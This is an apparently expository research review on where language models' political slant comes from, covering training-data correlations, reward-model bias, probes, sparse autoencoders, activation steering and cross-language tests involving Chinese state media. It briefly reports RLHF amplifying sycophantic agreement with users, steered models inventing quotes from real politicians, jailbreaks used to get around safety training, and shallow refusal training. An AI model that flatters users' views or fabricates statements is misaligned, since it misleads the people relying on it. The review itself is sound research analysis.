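Support for four of the eight policies counts as left-wing, and support for the other four counts as right-wing. Any left-leaning model or corpus will therefore have four positive and four negative stances, and this alone produces a high correlation between a left-leaning model and a left-leaning corpus. Suppose a model leaned left by the same amount on all eight policies, reflecting none of the differences between issues in any corpus. Its correlation with RefinedWeb, calculated from the published counts, would be 0.91, slightly higher than the 0.88 for Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb.

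The correlations are good evidence that the models and their data lean to the same side, but weak evidence that the strength of a model's stance on each issue follows the strength of that stance in its data. Testing the second claim would require recoding every policy so that positive always means left, then checking whether the models answer most firmly on the issues where their data is most lopsided. Ceron and colleagues observed this pattern for one issue, law and order, on which most of the datasets and most of the models have a weak stance.

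The pretraining corpora are also too similar to show which one a model's slant came from. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2's stances correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb's. Together, the last two figures imply a correlation of at least 0.84 between Falcon 2 and the Pile, even though Falcon 2 never trained on the Pile. The post-training data lean the same way, so a match between a chat model and its pretraining corpus could come from SFT.

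Ceron and colleagues say that their results are associative. They found that Olmo 3's training data lean left at both stages, and that the base model already leans left. To find out whether the data cause the lean, researchers have to change the data and see whether the model changes.

### Changing the pretraining text

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used six collections of text of about equal size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts in the same three groups, after filtering out hateful posts. They gave each model the Political Compass statements before and after this training. RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of writing continuations, so they had it complete a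 sentence of the form "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree".

The models generally moved towards the politics of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian) on a scale from −10 to 10. Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Feng and colleagues tried to produce an extreme model by using more partisan text and repeating it more often, but the scores stayed far from the ends of the scale.

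This experiment is causal evidence that pretraining text can give a model a slant, because the researchers changed only the text. It doesn't measure how much slant an ordinary corpus produces, because the partisan text came at the end and undiluted, whereas an ordinary corpus mixes its political documents with trillions of words on other subjects. The researchers also didn't turn the models into assistants afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show what post-training would have done to the new stances.

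### Changing the post-training data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding experiment on post-training. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each on one of two popular SFT datasets, WildChat (real conversations between users and GPT-3.5) or Alpaca (machine-written tasks and answers). Neither dataset is meant to teach political views. Throughout training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

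Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the full rise came within the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the share supporting immigration by 15 points. Each shift was toward the most common stance in the dataset, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supported immigration.

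The Alpaca result may not be a political slant. The model's answers tend to be supportive whatever the topic, so it may have learned to be agreeable, and on immigration an agreeable answer happens to be liberal. Even so, SFT can clearly set a model's expressed stance quickly.

Next the researchers applied preference optimization to the SFT models, using three algorithms and two standard datasets. They report minimal to no change. That fits the abortion results well, since the share of supportive answers rose by 5 to 11 points with one of the datasets. It fits the climate change results less well, since supportive answers rose by 20 points with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, and by 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Both increases are larger than the 15-point change on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues count as an effect of SFT with Alpaca.

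The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the data. In standard preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in length, tone or style, and seldom in stance, so training on them does little to shift the model's stance. To check this, the researchers had a language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and marked one side as preferred throughout. DPO then raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition, because the SFT model had rarely given such answers. SimPO had a smaller effect, and PPO barely changed the stances unless the researchers weakened its penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

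DPO therefore works best in the direction the model already leans. If SFT leaves a mild lean, preference pairs that favour the same side will increase it, while equally strong pairs favouring the other side would have trouble reversing it.

### How a reward model acquires a slant

In RLHF, the language model learns from the scores of a reward model. If those scores are higher for left-leaning answers, the language model will give more of them. The training objective from the first section makes it possible to say by how much. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the known solution, which for a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer amounts to

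odds after training = odds before training × exp[(score of left answer − score of right answer) / β]

The odds are the probability of the left answer divided by that of the right one, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the left answer scores 0.2 higher than the right one. Training then multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that gave the left answer 55% of the time would end up giving it 90% of the time, and a model with no lean, at 50%, would end up at 88%. Real training stops short of this ideal solution, but the example shows how a small difference in scores can produce a large slant in the answers. It also shows why the final percentage is weak evidence of whether the model leaned left beforehand.

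The people who compare the answers can tilt the scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that when raters prefer answers that agree with the user's stance, the learned reward favours agreement, and training on that reward increases agreement further. The same reasoning would apply to raters who slightly prefer answers from their own political side.

A reward model can lean left even when its training data contain almost no politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in similar style. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. The researchers then trained their own reward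 models to score true statements above false ones, using three sizes of Pythia base model and four datasets, which covered everyday facts, school science, facts from Wikipedia and common misconceptions. They removed the political examples they found, which made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the model still scored the left-leaning statements higher.

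Left-leaning statements on climate change may have scored higher partly because they were truer. But in the models trained on truthfulness, the left's advantage was largest on labour unions, where most of the disagreement is about values, and right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty and taxes. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. They also considered whether false statements and right-leaning ones share some quirk of wording, such as more negations. A simple model that uses only short runs of words learned a similar lean from the everyday facts but not from the other three datasets.

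The pretrained model is a plausible source of the lean. A reward model starts out as a language model, so it already associates political positions with many other features of text. When training raises the scores of statements that sound like an encyclopedia or a science lesson, it may also raise the scores of political statements that the pretrained model represents as similar. Ceron and colleagues counted about two and a half left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the Pile, Pythia's pretraining dataset. A good control would be to train the same models to prefer the *false* statements. If the left-leaning statements still scored higher, the lean would have to come from something other than truth.

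Christian and colleagues have since found strong evidence of such inheritance, though not on a left-right scale. They had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while models built on Google's Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma show the same difference in the probabilities they assign to these words.

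The researchers then trained reward models from both families on identical preference data. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped. Bringing the two families close together took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even that wasn't enough for models built on Qwen. These experiments started from chat versions of Llama and Gemma, so they don't separate the effects of pretraining from those of earlier post-training. They do show that preference data can fail to erase an existing difference in values.

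Other recent evidence makes it doubtful that reward models lean left in general. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) turned the scores of seven open reward models into answers to Pew survey questions and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models' answers were closest to those of people from the South and people with less formal education, and were a poor match for those of groups with more extreme political views. Two of the models, UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, appear to be among the three that favoured left-leaning statements in Fulay and colleagues' test.

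The two tests measure different things, which may explain why their results conflict. Fulay and colleagues compared the scores of two political statements, whereas Elle compared the distribution of scores across survey options with the distribution of human answers. If a reward model scores all the options about equally, it will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided, for the same reason that an incoherent base model looks centrist. Training depends on which answer scores higher, so the paired statements are probably more relevant to a chat model's slant. But GPT-3.5 wrote those statements and may have phrased one side's views more appealingly.

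### Amplified or added

The evidence for Olmo 3 favors the view that post-training amplified an existing slant. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the chat model on the six policies where its stance was significant, and the post-training data lean that way more heavily than the pretraining data. On the other two policies, post-training may have added the stance. However, some of the base model's lean may come from the instruction data in the later part of its pretraining.

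Bhatia and colleagues' experiments support the view that post-training adds the slant, since the same base model came out neutral or supportive depending on the SFT data. They show that this can happen, but not how often it explains the slant of a commercial model, whose developer doesn't publish its data. The truthfulness experiments don't fit neatly with either a pretraining or a post-training explanation. If Fulay and colleagues' reward models lean left because of associations in Pythia, a chat model trained on their scores would acquire its slant during post-training, but the slant would come from the pretraining corpus. A developer who checked the post-training data for political content would not find the cause.

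Tracing the data can't yet show whether post-training overrides the slant learned in pretraining or only masks it. That would require post-training data that contradict the pretraining data, and in Olmo 3 the two lean the same way on every policy. The closest case is WildChat, which made models answer neutrally on topics where they had previously taken sides more often. Its examples are mostly neutral, so they trained the models to avoid taking sides and did little to push them toward the opposite view. The models' answers alone can't show whether the earlier stances survived that training.

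## Looking inside the model for a stance its answers do not show

Researchers who have a model's weights can search its activations for a stance that its answers don't show. Tam did this for the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and she uses the results to support her claim that post-training masks the slant. Her experiments are good evidence that the chat model still distinguishes Republican from Democratic writing and that it is harder to push into partisan prose than the base model, but they don't show that it still has a stance of its own.

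### How a probe finds a partisan direction

Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 layers. For each token, it keeps a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, which every layer reads and adds to. Each hidden state is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the model represents a property of the text in a simple way, texts with that property will lie further along some direction in this space than texts without it.

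A probe searches for such a direction. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the chat model and recorded its hidden states. At each layer she then trained a logistic regression to predict the author's party:

P(Republican) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of 4,096 weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the party labels as well as possible. The trained weights w define the partisan direction. Multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the products gives the text's partisan score, w · h. The score is higher for text that resembles Republican tweets.

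The usual measure of a probe is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers and had passed 0.92 by layer 14. Tam chose layer 18 for her experiments because the signal is stable there and enough layers remain for a change to affect the text. The AUC at that layer was 0.935 on tweets held out from training. The average Democratic tweet scored −0.086 and the average Republican tweet 0.080, a gap of almost two standard deviations.

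A high AUC means that the activations contain information about party. It doesn't mean that the model uses this information when it writes.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits the direction into features

The partisan direction may combine many things, such as talk of border security and abortion rights, and differences in style. These are hard to separate because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition and use sparse autoencoders to undo it, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains.

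A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each hidden state from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, called a feature, and each z measures how active that feature is. Nearly all the z's are zero, and c is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt hidden state as close as possible to the original while limiting how many features can be active. Tam's dictionary has 32,768 features, and at most 64 can be active at once. Her first version only penalized large activations, and it failed because more than 27,000 features were active on an average input.

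Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Tam found recognizable political content in five of the ten features that mattered most for predicting party. One responds to attacks on the Biden administration, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responds to progressive advocacy, and its top 30 were all Democratic. These labels are interpretations and can miss other things a feature responds to. A feature she associates with social justice was also active on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

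### How steering tests whether a feature matters

Probes and autoencoders only find correlations. To test for an effect, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model is writing:

new h = h + α · d

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. If pushing along the progressive feature makes the text more progressive, that direction can influence the output. A good experiment also tries pushes of the same size in random directions, because any large enough push will disturb the text.

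### What Tam found in the two versions

Tam gave both models 84 unfinished sentences on political, historical, scientific and everyday subjects. She then scored both models' hidden states with the probe from the chat model.

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Average partisan score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Lowest and highest score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
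| Different features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |
| The five policy features | Active on some prompts | Zero on all 84 |

The two models' texts also differed. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster. It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's voice. The chat model responded to political prompts by describing the subject or listing arguments from several sides.

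In the steering experiment, Tam tested two of the policy features, three style features, and the full partisan direction on 12 prompts. When she steered the base model along the anti-Biden feature, it generated text calling federal diversity programs "a joke", and when she steered it along the progressive feature, the text called them a moral imperative. The chat model's answers described the programs in institutional language both times, with only a slight change of framing. On how to cook a steak, both models generated ordinary cooking advice in every steering direction. Tam concludes that post-training broke the causal path from these directions to the text.

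### What the scores can and cannot mean

The fall in the standard deviation from 0.235 to 0.07 does not clearly measure a change in partisanship, because Tam trained the probe on the chat model. She acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores therefore have no clear partisan meaning. The base model's score for the Heritage Foundation prompt, 1.253, is about 12 standard deviations above the average for tweets by Republican politicians. Half a sentence about a think tank is unlikely to be that much more Republican than those tweets, so the base model's hidden states probably lie outside the range in which the probe works.

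The chat model's scores are also a poor measure of politics. They average 0.169, higher than the average for Republican tweets, although the replies are balanced. Tam traced 0.114 of this average to the autoencoder's constant and 0.041 to features. Most of the 0.041 came from a single feature that responds to numbered points and cited sources, a format more common among Republicans in the tweet collection. A model can therefore score as slightly Republican because of how it formats its replies. Tam attributes the constant to the average congressional tweet, but this is hard to reconcile with her other figures, because any average of the tweets' scores must lie between −0.086 and 0.080. The two sets of scores may use different zero points.

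The prompt format could also have narrowed the chat model's scores. Developers normally wrap a user's message in special markers, and the last marker is the same whatever the user wrote. If Tam read the chat model's hidden state at such a marker, and the base model's at the last word of each unfinished sentence, the chat scores would be more alike for that reason alone. This difference would also help explain why the chat model repeatedly used the same few features. Running both models with and without the markers would show whether the format narrowed the scores.

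The five policy features were inactive on the 84 short prompts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Their numbers and descriptions match those in *The Amplifying Mirror*, where Tam built the dictionary from the chat model's hidden states. She couldn't have found these features unless they became active when the chat model read partisan tweets, so post-training has not switched them off. Most of the 84 prompts contain no partisan language, and even in the base model the features were active only sporadically. The anti-Biden feature, for example, was active on the prompt about the Heritage Foundation.

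### What the steering results show

Tam reports that steering moved the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both models, and she takes this as a sign that the chat model's representations still respond. But the equality follows from the definition of the score:

w · (h + αd) − w · h = α(w · d)

The hidden state h cancels out, so the shift doesn't depend on which model h comes from. For the anti-Biden feature at a strength of 6, it is 1.46, and it would be the same even if post-training had removed all partisanship from the model.

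The difference in the texts is evidence, because it depends on what each model does with the altered hidden state, but it is less clear what it is evidence for. Pushing along the policy features would also fail to bring back the old stance if post-training had overridden it, so an experiment supports masking only if it makes the stance return.

The strongest evidence that partisan writing can return comes from Tam's other paper, in which she pushed the chat model along the full partisan direction rather than along single features. She used 150 prompts and pushes of 15% to 30% of the hidden state's length. The text often changed sides. When pushed left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective", and when pushed right, it wrote that the plan would be "a nightmare for taxpayers". It also attributed invented statements to real politicians of the matching party.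 The partisan direction can therefore still change what the chat model writes, so "severed" is too strong a word for what post-training did. Tam herself cites this result as a sign that the model's neutrality is fragile.

The two experiments may have come out differently because a single feature captures only part of the direction, or because one pushed the model harder than the other. The prompt formats may also have differed. In the experiment with the full direction, some of the chat model's completions read like web pages. One included an invented newspaper byline, even though Tam had removed the partisan component rather than strengthened it. In the experiment with single features, the replies read like an assistant's. If the earlier prompts lacked the usual chat markers, the model's neutrality may depend on being addressed as an assistant.

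The chat model could be pushed to either side, as one would expect of a model that knows how each party writes, so even a complete change of sides doesn't reveal a hidden stance. A hidden stance should make the model easier to push to one side than the other, but Tam did not make that comparison.

It is also unclear what stance post-training would have masked. Tam's base model wrote against Medicare for All and in favour of abortion rights, and it adopted the voice of whichever organization the prompt named. Her examples are single completions, so they can't show that the model would take the same side again. They are consistent with a base model that continues text as a likely author would, and a chat model that mostly no longer does.

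Her evidence covers one small model, and she warns that the mechanism may not generalize to others. She also uses selected examples to show the effects of steering and doesn't report how often each model's text became partisan.

### Neutral prose and left-leaning questionnaires

Tam's chat model writes balanced prose, but chat models usually score left of centre on questionnaires. She attributes the difference to the questionnaires' forced choices. The model can complete an unfinished sentence by setting out several views, which is the style it learned in post-training. If it has to pick a side, its choice depends on its training and the wording of the item. She suggests that the left lean others have found may therefore be an artefact of the questionnaire format.

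The format can explain why the lean appears in one test and not in the other, but it can't by itself explain why the lean is to the left. A forced choice rules out a balanced answer without favouring either side, so a model with no lean should choose each side about equally often. When Aldahoul and colleagues gave base and chat versions the same survey questions in the same form, the chat versions answered further to the left, so post-training must have changed which answer the models give when forced to choose. Tam calls these answers defaults that happen to match progressive positions. Defaults that fall on the same side across many issues are still a slant, though it may not show until a model has to choose.

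Open-ended writing can be slanted too. When Potter and colleagues asked chat models open questions about Biden's and Trump's policies, the replies were more favourable in tone towards Biden's. A list of arguments for and against can also favour one side through the order of the arguments or the space each gets. Tam judged her 84 replies neutral but did not report ratings from independent readers.

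A direct test would put the same issues to Llama 3.1 8B as unfinished sentences, as forced choices, and as choices that include "no position". If the model nearly always chose "no position" when that was offered, and the left-wing answer when it wasn't, Tam would be right about why the two methods disagree. The forced answers would still matter for anyone who uses the model to rank or choose between proposals.

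### Earlier evidence that training bypasses a behaviour

Tam's interpretation follows earlier work on toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They trained a probe to recognize toxic comments, then looked for neurons that push the text in the direction the probe found. Each neuron has a key, which determines when it becomes active, and a value, which it adds to the hidden state when it does. Some values made swear words and insults more likely.

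The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer clean continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the weights had hardly changed, and the toxic values were still there. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the hidden states just enough to make the toxic neurons less active. To check this explanation, the researchers multiplied the keys of only seven toxic neurons by ten to make them respond more strongly. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its original level.

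Lee and colleagues have better evidence of a bypass for toxicity than Tam has for politics. They measured toxicity over many prompts and restored it to its old level by amplifying tenfold a handful of toxic neurons that DPO had left unchanged. But this amplification might make any model more toxic, so the match with the original level could be partly luck. Applying the same change to the model before DPO would have shown how much toxicity it adds by itself.

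Later work found that quieting toxic neurons explains only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They set each pretrained model's toxic neurons to their activity levels after DPO. In Llama, doing this to 256 neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO had lowered it to 0.241. Across the four models, toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the neurons of this type, not just the toxic ones.

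Both studies found that DPO barely changed the weights, which fits the idea that training bypasses old behaviour without deleting it. But Yang and colleagues' result is a reason not to judge a model by a few selected parts. If the effect of post-training on politics is spread as widely as the effect they studied, five features out of 32,768 may reveal little about it.

According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), Qi and colleagues found a different kind of shallowness, in which safety training can produce refusals mainly by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. The 2026 paper attributes this to a model's tendency to stay consistent with the text so far, so that once it has begun to refuse or comply, it tends to continue doing so.

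How deep post-training reaches depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version and measures how strongly each suppresses unsafe text at every position in the reply. Between the 20th and the 100th token, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that safety training that works through a model's written reasoning also changes its token probabilities throughout the response. Because of these differences between methods, a result for Llama 3.1 may not apply to a model with a newer training recipe. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, says that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings and doesn't establish that post-training changes only style.

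Tam's chat model opened its reply on abortion by calling it "a complex and sensitive topic". Its neutrality might depend on openings like this one, but she didn't measure how the two models' token probabilities differ at each position in the reply. An experimenter could supply a partisan opening and see whether the model continues with the same slant. The test would need openings from both parties, because a model that continues whichever one it is given is only being consistent with that opening.

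### Political directions in other models

Other researchers have found political directions too, so Tam's probe result is unlikely to be specific to one model. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found them in three open models by probing attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the output of selected attention heads shifts chat models' political answers in several languages. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) found the chat version of Gemma 2 9B easier to steer towards either political side than that of Llama 3.1 8B.

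These studies examined only models that had already gone through post-training, so they can't show what post-training changed. Tam's study is unusual in comparing a base model with its chat version.

There is also some evidence that recognizing a political view and acting on it depend on partly different structures in the model. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) steered a model along directions that predict politicians' ideology. These directions carried over well to detecting political bias in text, but less well to simulating how people vote. A direction learned from partisan tweets may likewise work well for identifying who wrote a text but poorly for predicting which policy the model would favour.

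### What a better internal test would need

A test that distinguishes a masked stance from mere knowledge of political views has to start with a stance the base model demonstrably has. Researchers would sample many answers on each issue, with varied openings, and keep the issues on which the base model reliably takes one side and the chat model stays neutral. They would need some issues on which the base model leans left and some on which it leans right, because otherwise a general leftward push from post-training could be mistaken for the return of an old stance.

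They would then train a separate probe on each model, using the same prompt format and position in the text. The labels should record which side the model's own answer goes on to take. Tam's labels record who wrote the text the model is reading, so her probe can't distinguish recognizing a political stance from being disposed to take it.

The most informative intervention would weaken the component that produces the balanced style, without pushing the model towards either party. Researchers could estimate that component by comparing the chat model's hidden states when it gives balanced answers and when it argues a case, using equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing cases. Suppose the base model supports free childcare in 80% of its answers and a cut in fuel tax in 75%, and opposes a wealth tax in 70%. If the chat model took similar sides without the balanced style, the old stances would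 have survived. If it split evenly, or leaned left on all three, the base model's stances would not explain its answers.

As a second check, the researchers would push the model towards each side of every issue, finding the smallest push that makes half the answers support the policy and the smallest that makes half oppose it. If post-training only masks the slant, the push towards the base model's stance should be the smaller one. Pushes in one political direction may be more effective in general, so this has to hold both on issues where the base model's stance was left-wing and on issues where it was right-wing. Random pushes of equal size would show how much of the effect comes from disrupting the model, and raters shouldn't know which intervention produced each answer.

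If the old stances came back in such a test, that would be strong evidence that post-training had only hidden them. If they didn't, the researchers might still have missed them, because post-training can spread its effects over many small changes that no single direction captures.

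## Asking in other languages, in role and under jailbreaks

Researchers can also look for a hidden stance by asking political questions in situations that post-training may have covered poorly. Pretraining data includes many languages, but post-training data may be mostly English. If post-training changed only the model's English answers, a stance learned from Chinese text could still appear in its Chinese answers. Researchers use role prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) for a similar reason, since these move the model out of its usual role as a helpful assistant.

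The evidence on languages is much better than that on roles and jailbreaks. It shows that a slant learned from text in one language can survive post-training in another, but not that post-training had been hiding the slant.

### What a gap between languages can show

A chat model may answer differently in two languages even if post-training affected both equally. The following scores are invented. They run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answers favour China's government.

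| | English | Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chat model, if post-training affects both languages equally | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chat model, if post-training affects only English | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Either chat model would look more favourable to the government in Chinese. But the base model's stance survives intact only if post-training affects English alone. To find out which has happened, researchers would have to ask both versions in both languages and compute

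(chat score − base score, in Chinese) − (chat score − base score, in English)

This value is 0 if post-training moved both languages equally and 0.3 if it moved only English. If a commercial model's base version is not public, nobody outside the company that developed it can calculate the value.

Even a clear difference between languages wouldn't always be evidence of masking. In this example, the base model was neutral in English, so post-training had no favourable stance to hide there. The model's answers in each language may reflect the training text in that language. The case for masking is stronger if the base model takes the same side in both languages and the chat model does so in only one.

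### Adding Chinese state media to Llama 2

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran an experiment in which they gave a model a new slant through pretraining text. They started with the base version of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news, meaning articles that newspapers published on a directive from the central government
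- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages of similar length, after the researchers had removed those that overlapped with state-coordinated media

Each model trained on 64,000 examples, and the researchers saved a copy after every 6,400. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, most of them in English. The original Llama 2 got this fine-tuning too, so the added Chinese text was the only difference between it and the other models.

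The researchers asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether the new model's answer or the original's was more favourable to China. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with about half if the added text had made no difference. Other state-controlled news had a smaller effect, and ordinary web pages had the smallest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages said yes. The model trained on scripted news said no and called China a democratic country.

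The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It carried over well to Japanese and less well to Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese, and appeared to a lesser extent in English. The main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

A stance learned from pretraining text can therefore survive fine-tuning in English, but the conditions of this test made survival easier. The researchers fine-tuned the model on general instructions that weren't chosen to change its view of China, and they used no preference optimization or safety training. The Chinese news was also the last text the model learned from before fine-tuning, and Waight and colleagues point out that recent examples tend to influence models more. They also say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

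The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning with the instructions translated into Chinese, and the slant became smaller for all three kinds of text. Because the content of the instructions was the same, this is the most direct evidence that post-training in the language of the question weakens a stance more than post-training in another language. However, the researchers measured the slant against the original model, which had also had the Chinese fine-tuning, so the difference could have shrunk partly because the original model's answers became more favourable. In the main experiment they also had GPT-4o rate each answer by itself, and doing the same after the Chinese fine-tuning would help to show whether this happened.

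### Commercial models asked in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues also looked for signs of the same process in commercial models. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for pages that shared long sequences of words with state-coordinated media. They found 3.1 million, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was 3% to 24% among pages that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions. Commercial models probably trained on such text too. When given the first half of a phrase typical of state-coordinated media, they completed it almost word for word 3% to 10% of the time.

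Next the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that the nine raters comparing them couldn't tell which language each had come from. On questions about China, the raters picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

When a language model judged the answers, the gap was larger in the bigger models. The judge rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and in 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party gave similar results. These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, but not by how much, so the differences in tone could be slight.

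The researchers also compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their official language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the models answered more favourably about its government in that language than in English. This pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead, using the same languages. They report that they later replicated the phrase completions, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country study on the newest models available when the paper came out.

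State control of the media plausibly explains the pattern across countries, but weaker post-training in some languages could also contribute. The sample includes Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, and developers probably have much less post-training data in those countries' languages than in Swedish or Danish. If so, post-training may have the least effect in the languages whose pretraining text is most favourable to the government. The questions about other countries make a general tendency towards praise unlikely, but they don't distinguish between these two causes.

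### English training that changed answers in five languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found much smaller differences between languages. They tested 15 chat models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, using the same 239 voting-advice statements as Ceron and colleagues' study of training data. In the six models that answered consistently enough to compare, overall political lean didn't differ significantly between English and any other language. The clearest difference on a single issue was that the models supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

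A model that gives similar answers in different languages may have learned a similar stance in each language separately, rather than one stance that the languages share. To test this, the researchers used only English to train two of the models, Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to take political sides. They drew 10,000 statements from party manifestos, half left-wing and half right-wing, and used DPO to make each model prefer either the left-wing or the right-wing response. Agreeing was the preferred answer as often as disagreeing, so a model couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything.

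The training moved the models' answers in all five languages, usually by similar amounts. Afterwards, Phi's answers showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama's showed only one, on the welfare state after right-wing training. The right-wing training had the larger effect overall, probably because both models already leaned left.

This result is a problem for the language test because, if English post-training changes Spanish answers just as much, asking in Spanish doesn't avoid its effect. A chat model that gives neutral answers in both languages could have lost its pretrained stance or be masking it in both. The absence of a gap between these five languages is therefore only weak evidence of override.

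### How both results can be right

Weeber and colleagues changed the post-training, whereas Waight and colleagues changed the pretraining text in their main experiment. English post-training could shift a model's slant by the same amount in every language and still leave an earlier gap between Chinese and English. That would not explain why the Western languages differed so little to begin with.

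One likely reason is that the questions covered different subjects. China's government controls much of what people publish about it in Chinese, so Chinese and English texts about it probably differ sharply. Weeber and colleagues asked about policies such as environmental protection and social welfare, on which French and German texts may be much more alike. The Western languages also share an alphabet and many word fragments, which may help what a model learns in one carry over to another. This fits the finding that the effect of the Chinese news spread most strongly to languages that share tokens with Chinese.

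A different script doesn't always produce a gap, though. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested models on pairs of countries, such as the United States and China, and found only marginal differences between prompts in English, Russian, French and Chinese. It measured which side the models chose, so it may have missed differences in tone that comparing two written answers would reveal. Weeber and colleagues' agree-or-disagree format could have missed them too. Each of their policy issues also had only 16 to 55 statements, so moderate differences between languages could have gone undetected.

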